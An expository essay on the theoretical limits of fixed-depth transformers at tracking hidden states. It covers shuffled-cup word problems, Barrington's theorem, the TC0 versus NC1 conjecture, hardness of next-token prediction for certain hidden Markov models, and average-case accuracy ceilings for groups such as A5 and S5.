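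Three cups are harder because the order of the swaps matters. A transformer can still track them in constant depth by counting twice. We can number the positions 1, 2 and 3, and treat numbers that differ by a multiple of 3 as the same position, so that 4 means 1 and 0 means 3. Swapping positions a and b then sends a ball at position x to a + b − x. For example, "swap 1 and 3" sends x to 4 − x, which exchanges 1 and 3 and leaves 2 in place. We can also add a "rotate" token, which sends x to x + 1. Every token then sends x to either c − x or c + x, for some number c.

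The text is a long calculation in which each swap reverses the sign of everything before it. A first stage counts the swaps so far at every token, and records the sign −1 if the count is odd and +1 if it is even. A second stage multiplies each token's c by the sign at that token and adds up the results. Suppose the ball starts at position 1:

| Token | c | Sign at this token | Sign × c |
|---|---|---|---|
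| swap 1 and 3 | 4 | −1 | −4 |
| rotate | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| swap 2 and 3 | 5 | +1 | +5 |
| swap 1 and 2 | 3 | −1 | −3 |

The last column adds up to −3. Adding the starting position gives −2, and multiplying by the final sign, −1, gives 2. Following the ball one token at a time gives the same answer. The ball goes from 1 to 3, returns to 1, stays there, and ends at 2.

The final multiplication is needed because a token's contribution changes sign once for every later swap. The sign at the token reflects the swaps so far and the final sign reflects all the swaps, so their product reflects only the later ones. Both stages only count and take remainders, which a circuit can do at all positions in parallel, so the number of stages does not grow with the length of the text.

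A group is solvable if it can be built from a finite number of commutative stages like these. Three cups take two stages, four cups take three, and no finite number is enough for five. The difference is in the commutators. With three cups, every commutator is a rotation or the identity. Rotations of three cups commute, so a commutator of commutators is always the identity, and an AND gate built from two other AND gates always outputs the identity. With four cups, this happens one level of nesting later. In A5, every element is a commutator, so nested commutators can produce elements other than the identity at any depth.

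### Shortcuts for automata with memory

Many updates have no inverse. For example, "Put the ball under cup 2" erases the ball's previous position. The functions of a process that includes such updates do not form a group. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem (1965) covers this general case by decomposing every finite automaton into simple groups and small memory units that tokens can overwrite.

If all the groups in the automaton are solvable, counters modulo fixed numbers can replace them. Liu and colleagues use this decomposition to build constant-depth transformers for every solvable semiautomaton. A single layer can implement a counter by using attention to add up earlier tokens, or a memory unit by using attention to find the most recent token that wrote to it. The components form a cascade in which each one reads the input and the states of earlier components, as the second stage for three cups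 used the signs from the first. *The Transformation Logics* places all such problems in ACC0, so circuits that count modulo a fixed number can solve them without majority gates.

For an automaton with |Q| states, this construction needs depth at most proportional to |Q|² log |Q|, regardless of the length of the text. However, the vectors can grow exponentially with the number of states, and the feedforward network grows with the text length T because it has to store the remainder of every possible count. Using a periodic function such as a sine would remove the network's dependence on T. The theorem is therefore much more useful for judging what a fixed automaton needs as texts grow than for judging whether a model of ordinary size can track a state with many values.

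Some automata can be tracked with far fewer layers. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a walker moves left or right along a corridor of n cells and stays put when a wall blocks the way. A transformer of depth 2 can track the walker for every n by finding the last time the walker stood at a wall and counting steps from there.

Training does find shortcuts, at least for a fixed input length. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using random sequences of 100 tokens. With enough layers, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy on new sequences for every semiautomaton, including those for A5 and S5. This is compatible with the circuit limits, since 100 permutations can be combined in pairs, then pairs of pairs, in seven rounds. Inside some trained models, they found attention heads that spread their weight evenly, consistent with counting,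 and others that detected the walls of the corridor.

These solutions worked less well on inputs unlike the training data. A model trained on strings with equally many 0s and 1s on average became less accurate on parity when the share of 1s changed, and it did worst on counts that had been rare in training. This would be expected if the model computes parity from a count, because it then has to learn separately whether each count is odd or even. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training.

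Merrill and colleagues compared three groups with 60 elements each: a commutative group, a non-commutative solvable group, and A5. Because their multiplication tables are the same size, any difference in difficulty has to come from the structure of the groups. They measured how many layers a trained transformer needed to reach 90 percent accuracy on whole sequences. For A5 this number grew with the length of the sequence, as the theory predicts. It also grew for the solvable group, even though TC0 circuits can handle that group at constant depth.

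Merrill and colleagues offer two explanations. Their transformers may be unable to express the constant-depth solution, since an ordinary transformer may be weaker than TC0, or training may fail to find it. The construction by Liu and colleagues makes the second explanation more likely for wide enough transformers. Either way, finding that deeper models do better on longer inputs does not by itself show that a problem lies outside TC0.

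### Chess moves, code and swapped objects

Following a text involves the hard problem if the text can encode arbitrary shuffles of five objects. In the clearest example, from Merrill and colleagues, Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each have a coin, and all the coins are dimes except Carl's. Alice and Carl trade coins, then two others trade, and so on. Working out who has the odd coin at the end means following one object through a list of swaps, which is the same NC1-complete problem as tracking the ball under five cups.

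How hard the story is to track depends on its wording. If every sentence stated who now held the odd coin, a model could look up only the latest sentence, which takes one memory unit. Merrill and colleagues observe that the version with trades is NC1-complete, unlike the format of an earlier entity-tracking test.

The proof for chess uses a notation that records only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, such as "a7c7". It places a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black moves the first to c8 through a7 and c7, and the second to a8 through c6 and a6. Meanwhile, White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Similar sequences swap other pairs, so a fixed list of moves can represent each permutation of the five pieces. A model that could always give the rook's final position could therefore also solve the word problem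 of S5.

Standard chess notation includes the type of piece that moves, and Merrill and colleagues caution that this may make tracking easier. With a single rook on the board, for example, the latest rook move would show where the rook stands. Their proof also omits the rule that repeated positions can end a game in a draw. The result therefore applies to an idealised game of unlimited length, written in one particular notation.

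Computer code provides an example with fewer artificial assumptions. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that gives the variables a, b, c, d and e the values 0 to 4 and then permutes those values line by line. The last line asserts the value of a, so the model must track every assignment that affects a to predict that value correctly. In a harder version, the variables hold positions in a long list of bits, and the model must predict the bit at position a. In the paper's experiments, a small transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of updates grew. Real programs do rearrange variables, but rarely thousands of times in a row without printing anything.

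Evaluating a logical formula written out in the text is also NC1-complete, so such a transformer cannot do it exactly if TC0 is different from NC1. The limits for trades, chess and code depend on the same assumption.

### How safe is the conjecture?

The claim that fixed-depth transformers can't track some hidden states exactly is open to objection because it rests on an unproved conjecture. Barrington's theorem strengthens this objection because it showed that tracking the order of just five objects is enough for computations that seemed to need much more memory. Shallow threshold circuits might also be more powerful than expected.

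The main reason to believe the conjecture is that, if it were false, polynomial-size threshold circuits of any constant depth, even 1,000,000, could be reduced to one fixed depth with only a polynomial increase in size. Suppose a polynomial-size threshold circuit of depth D could multiply a list of permutations of five objects. Barrington's construction turns every formula in NC1 into such a list, which the circuit could then evaluate. A fixed depth slightly above D would therefore be enough for everything in NC1, which includes everything in TC0. Decades of work on parallel algorithms have produced no way to reduce depth like this, which is a good reason to doubt that one exists, but not a proof.

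Results about restricted circuits give some support to the idea that extra layers add power that no polynomial increase in size can replace. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) reviews what Andrew Yao and then Johan Håstad and Mikael Goldmann proved about monotone threshold circuits, which have no NOT gates or negative weights. For every depth t, there is a function that a linear-size formula of depth t can compute with alternating layers of AND and OR gates, but any monotone threshold circuit of depth t − 1 that computes it has exponential size.

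The theorem is limited evidence about transformers, because the difficulty it proves comes from forbidding negation, and transformers use negative weights freely. Håstad and Goldmann noted that general threshold circuits, which allow negation, can compute their hard functions at much smaller depth.

In 2010 Eric Allender and Michal Koucký showed that a modest lower bound would separate TC0 from NC1. It would be enough to prove that, for some fixed ε > 0, threshold circuits of every constant depth need at least n^(1+ε) gates to solve a problem such as the word problem of S5.

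To prove that no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can multiply n permutations, it would be enough to rule out circuits of almost linear size, but no one has done so. This would be enough because a long product splits into shorter ones. Suppose some constant-depth circuit multiplies n permutations with n³ gates. We can split the list into blocks of length n^0.1 and use a copy of the circuit on each block. Each of the n^0.9 copies has n^0.3 gates, so this round uses n^1.2 gates and leaves n^0.9 permutations. After ten such rounds, only one permutation remains. The depth is ten times as large but still constant, and the total size is at most 10·n^1.2. Smaller blocks bring the exponent as close to 1 as we like, and the same argument works for any polynomial in place of n³.

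Analyzing transformers more closely does not avoid this problem in general. With polynomial padding and logarithmic precision, transformers compute exactly TC0, so proving that none of these padded models can track five shuffled cups would also prove that TC0 differs from NC1. Ordinary transformers may be weaker, so a direct proof for them remains possible.

### Limits that need no conjecture

Transformers with constant precision stay within AC0 if their sums saturate, so they provably cannot track five shuffled cups exactly. If AC0 circuits could solve the word problem of A5, Barrington's translation would put all of NC1 inside AC0. But NC1 includes parity, which AC0 circuits provably cannot compute.

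When precision grows with n, the unconditional results concern a different task, composing functions that the prompt itself defines. For example, a prompt might list every employee's manager and every manager's home city, then ask which city Ann's manager lives in. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single transformer layer answers such questions incorrectly with some probability once the lists are too long for the layer's size. It does not prove that the layer always fails. The proof uses a limit on how much information the layer can bring to the final position. The layer has to gather this information before it has identified Ann's manager, and it cannot gather every manager's city.

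Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first unconditional lower bound for decoders with any constant number of layers. Decoders are transformers with the masked attention used in current language models. For a model with L layers, the task is to evaluate a chain of L functions. Each function's output goes into the next function, along with one part of a query at the end of the prompt. The function needed last appears first in the prompt.

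This order prevents the model from composing the functions before it reaches the query. If the functions did not depend on the query, a position in the middle of the text could look up its own output in an earlier function, combining two steps in advance. Here the lookup also requires the relevant part of the query, which comes later in the text, so the position can't attend to it. The final position therefore has to do the lookups, roughly one per layer.

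To turn this idea into a proof, Chen and colleagues describe the model as a conversation between players, each holding one block of text. In each layer, later players send questions to earlier ones and receive short replies. The earlier players do not remember the questions. Round by round, the proof constructs a large set of prompts that the later players still can't tell apart. After L rounds, the final player has received identical replies for prompts that require different answers, so it must be wrong on at least one of them.

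A model with L + 1 layers can solve the task with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of log n, while a model with L layers needs polynomially many. Encoders, in which positions can also attend to later text, need only about log L layers because every position can see the query. The proof depends on the decoder's one-way attention. Chen and colleagues show that a comparable bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough on circuit lower bounds, so proving one faces the same kind of obstacle as separating TC0 from NC1.

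The theorem applies only to extremely long inputs. For an input of n tokens, the one-layer bound holds when the product of the number of attention heads, the size of each head and the number of bits per number is at most n^(1/16). For two layers, the product must be at most n^(1/256). A layer whose heads hold 4,096 16-bit numbers in total has a product of 65,536, so the one-layer bound starts to apply at 2²⁵⁶ tokens, about 10⁷⁷. The result shows that depth matters in principle, but it does not predict where a particular model will fail.

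Chen and colleagues use a different task for each number of layers, and one additional layer is enough to solve it. The claim about five shuffled cups is instead that no fixed number of layers can solve that one task once the input is long enough. At logarithmic precision, this claim depends on TC0 being different from NC1.

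## Does predicting the next token require those states?

A transformer outputs a next-token distribution, not a hidden state. It might therefore predict a text perfectly without ever working out where the ball is. The argument that the circuit limits apply to prediction as well has four steps:

1. Some simple process has a hidden state that is NC1-hard to track.
2. The distribution of its next token depends on that state.
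3. A predictor that outputs this distribution exactly has therefore computed the state.
4. No transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute the state at every input length, unless TC0 equals NC1.

If all four steps hold, no fixed-depth transformer is an ideal predictor of that process at every length. The last step follows from Barrington's theorem and the TC0 bound. Whether the other three hold depends on the process.

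### Turning shuffles into text

A word problem includes the list of shuffles as input, but an HMM has to generate the list, so Hu and colleagues have it draw each shuffle at random. The hidden state consists of the ball's position and the next shuffle. At each step, the HMM outputs that shuffle, moves the ball accordingly and draws a new shuffle, with equal probability for each. With five positions and two kinds of shuffle, ten hidden states are enough for an NC1-hard process.

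In CyclicHMM-DET, each token moves the ball one step around a loop that passes through every position, and different tokens can use different loops. If all tokens used the same loop, tracking the ball would only require counting. But with five positions, any two loops generate all of A5 unless repeating one of them gives the other, so a few loops chosen at random will almost always make the process hard.

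This hardness is sensitive to noise. Hu and colleagues also define a version in which the ball occasionally moves one step backwards along the loop instead of forwards, with probability 0.01 in their experiments. For five positions, we calculate that each token then shrinks the distance between any two beliefs by at least 0.68 percent, so at most about a thousandth of the original distance remains after 1,000 tokens. A predictor that is allowed a small error can therefore ignore older tokens, and a fixed number of layers is enough for a window of fixed size.

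So for this process, any constant amount of noise removes the limit at unbounded length. But the noise may have little effect on short texts. By the same calculation, up to 44 percent of the difference can remain over the 120 tokens that Hu and colleagues used for training.

### A hard state that no prediction uses

CyclicHMM-DET satisfies step 1 of the argument but not step 2. Tracking the ball is NC1-hard, but the process draws every token uniformly, wherever the ball is. The ideal predictor therefore gives each of the m possible tokens a probability of 1/m at every position, which a transformer with no layers can do.

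A belief over the states of an HMM can therefore contain much more than is needed for prediction. In this example, the belief includes the ball's exact position, but past tokens contain no information about future ones, so the smallest sufficient statistic is empty.

A hardness result about beliefs therefore does not automatically limit prediction. Hu and colleagues show that, unless TC0 equals NC1, transformers with logarithmic precision, polynomial width and fixed depth cannot approximate the belief states of every HMM with an error that shrinks polynomially in the text's length. CyclicHMM-DET can be one of the HMMs on which they fail, even though they can predict its tokens perfectly.

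### Printing the state now and then

Hu and colleagues make the hidden state matter for predicting the next token in a second construction, CyclicHMM-HARD. It shuffles as before, but after each token, with small probability α, it prints a special signal followed by the hidden state, then resumes shuffling.

The **occasional-reveal process** is a version of this construction that uses the group A5. Its hidden state is an arrangement of five cups, which starts in a known order and can become any of the 60 even permutations. At each step, the process does one of two things:

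- With probability 1 − α, it picks one of the 60 permutations at random, prints it and applies it to the cups.
- With probability α, it prints the signal "*" and then prints the current arrangement as the next token.

At most positions the ideal prediction is still constant, with probability α for the signal and (1 − α)/60 for each permutation. Directly after a signal, however, it puts all the probability on the current arrangement, so step 2 now holds.

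Step 3 holds as well, because we can use an exact predictor of this process to multiply any list of permutations in A5. We write the list as a text, append "*", and take the most probable next token, which is the product. Every list has a positive probability of occurring, so an exact predictor must be correct on it. Finding the largest of a fixed number of probabilities takes a small circuit. If the predictor were a transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision, the predictor and this circuit together would be a TC0 circuit for the word problem of A5, and TC0 would equal NC1.

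A single prediction does not always identify the state so directly, because several beliefs can give the same next-token distribution. In the harder coding task from *Olmo Hybrid*, for example, the variables hold positions in a list of bits. The answer is the single bit at position a, which cannot distinguish all five possible values of a.

But an exact predictor has to be right for every list of bits. We can run it on five copies of the program, each with a five-bit list whose only 1 is in a different position. The copy for which it predicts a 1 gives the value of a. Running the copies in parallel adds no depth, so exact prediction is still as hard as tracking the state.

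The reveals also make the process easier in one respect. Once the arrangement has appeared in the text, the predictor needs only the shuffles that came after it. Hu and colleagues set α to 1/120, which would give an average of 119 shuffles between reveals. A run of at least 2,000 shuffles would follow a reveal only about once in 19 million times. Such runs are always possible, though, and exact prediction requires the right answer after runs of every length. (Their transformers also struggled to learn CyclicHMM-HARD on short texts, which is a problem of training rather than of circuit depth.)

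### How exact does an exact prediction have to be?

Some tolerance is necessary, because otherwise almost every model would fail merely because of rounding. In the two-state example, the beliefs of 0.727 and 0.273 are exactly 8/11 and 3/11, and neither can be written with a finite number of binary digits.

For the occasional-reveal process, the tolerance can be large. A predictor identifies the arrangement if it gives the correct one more than half of the probability after a signal. Choosing the right permutation is the difficult part, and it would remain difficult even if we kept only the first digit of each probability.

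Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception*, turn this kind of argument into a theorem about whole distributions over text. They use a ball under one of five cups, with the ball starting at position 1. At each step, the process prints the ball's position with probability 1/2. Otherwise it applies and prints one of two equally likely shuffles. The first swaps the cups at positions 1 and 2 and those at positions 3 and 4. The second moves the cup at position 1 to position 3, the one at 3 to 5, and the one at 5 to 1. Applying the first and then the second moves every cup one place along, with the last going to position 1. The two shuffles together generate the group A5.

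The process has 15 hidden states and seven tokens. No signal precedes a reveal, so the ideal predictor must put half its probability on the ball's current position at every step.

The theorem assumes that TC0 differs from NC1. It applies to transformers with any fixed number of layers, attention heads, numbers per head and bits per number. For each such configuration, the divergence between the HMM's distribution and that of any transformer with that configuration stays above some positive value. What this result means depends on how Yang and colleagues define the divergence.

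They start with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much worse one distribution predicts a source than the source's own distribution does. Before calculating it, they allow each of the model's probabilities to change by up to about 1 percent, in whichever direction lowers the divergence most. If the right probability is 0.9592 and the model gives 0.96, the difference does not count.

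This tolerance is meant to allow for small rounding errors. The 16-bit format bfloat16, for instance, rounds every number between 1 − 1/512 and 1 + 1/256 to 1. Yang and colleagues distinguish such numerical errors from logical ones, such as failing to give 37 as the sum of 18 and 19. The tolerance doesn't cover a model that puts its probability on the wrong cup.

They then combine the errors at all positions into one number:

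D = Σ 2⁻ᵗ × min(1, Dₜ), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, ...

Here Dₜ is the average error at token t over texts that the HMM generates, after the allowance for rounding. The weights fall so quickly that all the tokens after the twentieth together have less than a millionth of the total weight. A transformer that predicted the first 20 tokens perfectly and was useless from then on would have a divergence below 0.000001. The theorem rules out a divergence of zero but allows very small ones.

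The proof shows how small the guaranteed gap can be. There are 2ᵀ texts that begin with T shuffles and no reveal, and each has probability 4⁻ᵀ. If D is below 2^(−3T−3), then after every one of these texts the transformer must give the right position more than 0.6 of the probability it gives to the five positions. Its most probable position is then the right answer for every list of T shuffles.

All transformers with the same configuration correspond to circuits that share a depth and a polynomial limit on size. If TC0 differs from NC1, such circuits are too small to track the ball at some length T, so D is at least 2^(−3T−3) for that T. The theorem does not give a value for T, but if T were 100, the lower bound on D would be about 6 × 10⁻⁹².

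The gap also depends on the configuration. For any T, a large enough transformer can handle the first T tokens, and the tokens after them add at most 2⁻ᵀ to the divergence. Larger transformers can therefore come arbitrarily close to the HMM by this measure, so Yang and colleagues claim only that the family of all transformers does not contain the HMM, meaning that no transformer reaches zero divergence.

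The conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1 may be unnecessary for the models the theorem literally covers. Yang and colleagues keep precision constant and note that such transformers lie in AC0, but treat them as TC0 circuits anyway so that the result does not depend on low precision. Constant-precision transformers whose sums saturate provably cannot track five shuffled cups, so they fail on this HMM whether or not TC0 equals NC1.

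### Does the model have to carry the state along?

An ideal next-token predictor does not need the full belief state at every position. In the occasional-reveal process, the arrangement of the cups affects the next token only directly after a signal. A belief about the whole future must still include the arrangement at every position, because later reveals depend on it.

A recurrent network can't take advantage of this difference. Its internal state is all it keeps of the past, so it has to maintain the arrangement in case a signal comes. A transformer can still attend to every earlier shuffle, so with enough layers it could compute the whole product in the pass that reads the signal, without tracking the arrangement before then.

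An exact next-token predictor indirectly determines the probability of every continuation, because that probability is the product of the continuation's next-token probabilities. But calculating it this way takes one forward pass per token, and it doesn't require any single vector to contain the belief about the future.

Some processes have too many hidden states for a model to store the full belief explicitly, as a probability for each state. Yang and colleagues imagine a world of 100 cells, each in one of ten states, so the world has 10¹⁰⁰ possible states. An agent moves from cell to cell, and each token gives its location and the state of the cell there, so there are only 1,000 different tokens. A model may still be able to work out what it needs to know about the cells the agent could reach next.

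Yang and colleagues suggest that a transformer might store the past in a half-processed form, spread over many positions, and finish the computation when a prediction requires it. They call this a lazy representation and offer it as a possible explanation of how transformers model complicated processes, not as a theorem.

Computing a state and storing it in a readable form are different requirements. After a signal, the final vector must contain the arrangement in a form that the output layer can convert into the right token. Exact prediction does not require this at other positions or in lower layers. The model might still compute the arrangement when needed, even if a researcher could not read it from the vectors before a signal. The circuit limit applies either way, because it covers everything the model can do in the pass that must produce the answer.

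### How much ordinary text works like this?

Ordinary text poses this problem only under fairly demanding conditions. It must describe at least five things being rearranged in a way that doesn't reduce to counting or overwriting, and the rearranging must continue for a long time without the text restating where they are. Some later token must then depend on the final arrangement.

Computer code is the clearest case. Merrill and colleagues trained their small models on variable-permuting programs with "assert" statements along the way that give the current value of a variable. These programs are close to an occasional-reveal process written in Python. Chess records reveal the state more gradually. Each move has to be legal, so the probable next moves always depend on where the pieces are, but a single move gives only partial information about the position.

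The claim is weaker for natural language. Merrill and colleagues write that variants of hard state tracking "could conceivably manifest" as part of predicting natural language. Yang and colleagues go further, arguing that people constantly update hidden states when they follow a conversation or read a book. They find it hard to believe that a constant number of steps could always replace these updates. They give the example of a real analysis course, where students need to understand measurable sets before measurable functions and the Lebesgue integral.

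This is a reason to expect sequential work in ordinary text, but not much evidence that the work is NC1-hard. People also follow a walker along a corridor one step at a time, yet a two-layer transformer can track the walker over any number of steps. Later sentences simply replace much of what a reader keeps track of, such as which room a character is in. The fact that people learn real analysis in order may be better evidence about how people learn than about how deep a computation must be to predict the next word.

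Merrill and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by comparing two large models. They trained Olmo Hybrid, a seven-billion-parameter model designed to be closely comparable to the transformer Olmo 3, but replaced three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent layers that can track states such as the arrangement of five cups. The hybrid reached the same loss as Olmo 3 on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, with 35 percent fewer training tokens. Merrill and colleagues hypothesize that a model able to express more kinds of computation can learn more of the many small tasks in its training text, and they leave this for others to test.

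The result is compatible with hard state tracking being common in web text, but a lower average loss does not show which tokens became easier to predict. Two other results from the same work make explanations based on state tracking alone less convincing.

In Merrill and colleagues' scaling estimates, a purely recurrent model, which can also track such states, needs about a fifth more training tokens than a transformer at one billion parameters. At the end of the main training phase, the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on coding tests (17.1 against 19.6), although hard state tracking should be easiest to find in code. After another training phase, the hybrid scored slightly higher (32.9 against 32.1). Coding tests may rarely require a model to follow variables through long permutations, so we can't tell from these scores how often ordinary code does.

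## Can a fixed-depth transformer still be right most of the time?

A single wrong answer counts as a failure of exact tracking. If TC0 differs from NC1, every family of polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits gets some list of five-cup shuffles wrong, but those lists might be so rare that nobody would ever encounter one. A transformer that was wrong on one text in a trillion would still be an excellent predictor.

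A fixed-depth transformer can be right most of the time on some distributions of text. He and colleagues describe one such distribution for the group A5, the 60 even permutations of five objects. Nearly every token is the identity, which leaves all the cups in place, and lists of n tokens in which more than three move a cup have a total probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. A threshold circuit can count to find the first three tokens that move a cup, then look up their product in a table of 60³ = 216,000 rows. This circuit is wrong only on lists that almost never occur. Exact tracking is as hard as before because it must handle those lists too.

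Assuming a slightly stronger form of the usual conjecture, a constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can't do noticeably better than guessing on long lists where each token is equally likely to be any of the 60 permutations. Tokens between reveals in the occasional-reveal process are distributed this way.

### The best accuracy a shallow circuit can reach

For a fixed depth d and exponent s, the **average-case ceiling** of a task at length n is the best accuracy that any circuit with at most d levels and nˢ gates can reach on random inputs of that length. The circuit may use random bits. He et al., who use this measure for transformers, point out that d and s must stay fixed as n grows. Otherwise, a lookup table would reach accuracy 1 at every length.

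One forward pass of a transformer with logarithmic precision corresponds to a circuit with some particular d and s, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling for those values, however it was trained. (He and colleagues mainly use ceilings to study models whose written intermediate steps have been erased, but the bound applies equally to a model that answers at once.)

An accuracy ceiling has to be compared with blind guessing. The product of a random list of elements of A5 is equally likely to be any of the group's 60 elements, so a guess is right 1/60 of the time, or about 1.67 percent. He et al. call a task maximally serial if its accuracy ceiling falls to the guessing rate as the inputs grow.

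### Disguising a list as a random one

The proof that A5 gives such a task shows how to turn a circuit that does well on random lists into one that does well on every list. Suppose an adversary hands us the list g₁, g₂, ..., gₙ on which the circuit performs worst. We can disguise it:

1. Draw n + 1 elements h₀, h₁, ..., hₙ of A5 independently, with equal probability for each of the 60.
2. Replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ hᵢ. A list of three becomes h₀⁻¹g₁h₁, h₁⁻¹g₂h₂, h₂⁻¹g₃h₃.
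3. Run the circuit on the new list.
4. Multiply the circuit's answer by h₀ on the left and by hₙ⁻¹ on the right.

In the product of the new list, every h except the two at the ends cancels with its inverse. For the list of three, this leaves h₀⁻¹(g₁g₂g₃)h₃. Step 4 removes the two end terms, so it gives the old product whenever the circuit has multiplied the new list correctly.

The new list is also completely random, whatever the old one was. For any value of h₀, the element h₀⁻¹g₁h₁ is equally likely to be any of the 60, because h₁ is random. Given h₁, the same is true of the next element because h₂ is random, and so on to the end. All 60ⁿ lists are therefore equally likely, so the circuit succeeds equally often whichever list the adversary chooses.

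If the circuit is right on 90 percent of random lists, this procedure is right 90 percent of the time on every list. We can then repeat it with fresh random elements and take the most common answer.

A problem that allows this is called random self-reducible. In *Shielding circuits with groups* (2014), Miles and Viola credit the technique for group products to a 1988 paper by Joe Kilian. Their version leaves out h₀ and hₙ, so the product stays the same and the list is otherwise random.

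Step 2 requires a token for each of the group's 60 elements, since any of them can appear in the disguised list. The argument therefore doesn't directly cover a process with only two kinds of shuffle, even if those two generate all of A5.

### From a small edge to a perfect circuit

Taking the most common answer may fail if the circuit is barely better than guessing, because some wrong answers may be more common than the right one. Suppose a circuit is right on 2 percent of random lists, and its wrong answers all differ from the right one by a rotation of three cups. A5 contains 20 such rotations, and the random h₀ spreads the errors evenly over them. After many repetitions, each of the 20 wrong answers has about 4.9 percent of the votes, the right answer has 2 percent, and the other 39 elements have none.

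The votes still identify the right answer. The circuit only ever runs on random lists, so its errors form the same pattern around the right answer whichever list we started with. We can store this pattern in the circuit as a table of 60 numbers. The circuit then checks how well the votes fit the pattern around each of the 60 elements, and picks the element with the best fit.

This would fail only if the pattern looked nearly the same around two different elements. He and colleagues rule that out with a property of A5. Suppose shifting the pattern by some non-identity element u leaves it nearly unchanged. Because h₀ spreads the errors evenly, shifting the pattern by h u h⁻¹ also leaves it nearly unchanged, for every h in A5.

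Because A5 is a simple group, products of such elements and their inverses give the whole group. The pattern would therefore be nearly unchanged under every shift, so each element would get about 1/60 of the votes. But the right answer gets 1/60 + δ, where δ is the circuit's advantage over guessing. This is a contradiction if there are enough votes to measure the pattern finely.

The number of repetitions needed grows in proportion to n/δ². If δ is at least 1/nᵏ for some fixed k, this number is polynomial in n. The repetitions can run in parallel, and threshold gates can count the votes, so the depth stays constant.

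The last step is to remove the randomness. With enough repetitions, the probability of a wrong result on any one list is at most 60⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾/4. There are 60ⁿ lists, so the expected number of lists with a wrong result is at most 1/240. Some choice of the random elements must therefore give the right result on every list, and we can build that choice into the circuit. This gives a constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit that correctly multiplies every list of elements of A5. By Barrington's theorem, such circuits would put NC1 inside TC0.

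A fixed-depth transformer that stayed at 2 percent accuracy on random lists of every length would therefore refute the conjecture, just as one that stayed at 100 percent would. *Non-deterministic Quasi-Polynomial Time is Average-case Hard for ACC Circuits* uses Barrington's theorem and a random self-reducible NC1-complete language for a similar purpose, in a proof that strengthens a worst-case circuit bound into an average-case one.

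### Who proved it, and under what assumption

Miles and Viola proved the hardness result for circuits while studying how to protect cryptographic hardware. An attacker who measures a chip while it computes may learn more than its output. Their defence encodes each bit as a list of elements of A5 whose product is one of two fixed elements, so the attacker must learn something about the product to learn the bit.

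They show that, if TC0 differs from NC1, small constant-depth threshold circuits can barely distinguish random lists with a given product from completely random lists. For every k, and for infinitely many lengths n, no such circuit with at most nᵏ gates has an advantage greater than n⁻ᵏ.

He and colleagues show that a limit on distinguishing lists also limits prediction. Suppose a circuit predicts the product with accuracy 1/60 + δ. For each element α, we compare how often the circuit outputs α on lists whose product is α with how often it outputs α on all lists. Over the 60 elements, the first frequencies sum to 1 + 60δ and the second to at most 1. So for some α the two frequencies differ by at least δ, and checking whether the output is α distinguishes the two kinds of list.

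The same calculation applies to predicting the position of a single ball under one of five cups. If a circuit could do this with accuracy 1/5 + δ, then for some α, checking whether it predicts the position α moves the ball to would distinguish lists with product α from random ones. So at the lengths where Miles and Viola's theorem applies, shallow circuits can't achieve accuracy noticeably above 1/5.

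He and colleagues also give the direct proof with the stored pattern of errors, and apply the bound to any transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision. They assume that every family of shallow circuits fails on some list at all sufficiently large lengths. This is slightly stronger than the usual conjecture, which only requires each family to fail at infinitely many lengths and so gives the bound only at infinitely many lengths. Under the stronger assumption, for every d, s and k, the ceiling for A5 is at most 1/60 + n⁻ᵏ for all sufficiently large n. How large n must be depends on d, s and k, and the theorem doesn't give a value.

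Both versions of the assumption have to cover non-uniform circuits, because the proof builds a table and a choice of random elements into the circuit for each input length.

For constant-precision transformers whose sums saturate, the bound again needs no conjecture, because Miles and Viola prove unconditionally that polynomial-size AC0 circuits have only a negligible advantage on products in A5. This holds even if the circuit also has a number of majority gates proportional to log² n. But a circuit for ordinary attention at logarithmic precision needs many more majority gates than that, because it adds up long lists of numbers at every position.

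Parity is also hard for AC0 circuits on average. In a 2014 result cited by He and colleagues, Johan Håstad showed that polynomial-size AC0 circuits compute the parity of random n-bit strings with accuracy at most 1/2 + 2^(−n/polylog n), where polylog n is a power of log n. A constant-precision transformer can therefore hardly do better than chance at identifying which of two cups hides the ball after a long random list of swaps.

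### Four groups and their ceilings

A threshold circuit can beat blind guessing on some hard word problems, such as that of S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. This problem is just as hard to solve exactly, but the circuit can count the odd permutations in a list to find out whether their product is even or odd. This leaves 60 equally likely candidates, so the circuit is right 1/60 of the time, compared with 1/120 for a blind guess. Miles and Viola chose A5 for their defence because an attacker who could compute parity would learn something about every product in S5.

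He and colleagues prove that a shallow circuit can't noticeably beat 1/60 accuracy on S5, under the same assumption as for A5. A circuit can reach 1/60 by finding whether the product is even or odd and guessing among the 60 elements that match. The vote can't recover the answer from these guesses because they are spread equally over the 60 elements. Noticeably higher accuracy would break this tie and lead to a perfect circuit, which the assumption rules out.

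The other two groups have 60 elements each and are solvable, so their ceiling is 1. Z60 is a clock with 60 positions, and its tokens are steps forward. Each element of A4 × Z5 pairs an even permutation of four cups with a position on a five-hour clock.

Counting tokens without regard to order solves Z60 completely, but only part of A4 × Z5. For A4 × Z5, the counts determine the Z5 component and narrow the A4 component to one of three classes of four permutations, because those classes add modulo 3. To choose among the four remaining candidates, the circuit needs another stage of counting, in which each token's effect depends on the classes of the tokens around it.

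| Group | Blind guess | Counting without order, then guessing | Ceiling for long lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 1/60 | 1 | 1 |
| A4 × Z5 | 1/60 | 1/4 | 1 |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 | 1/60 |
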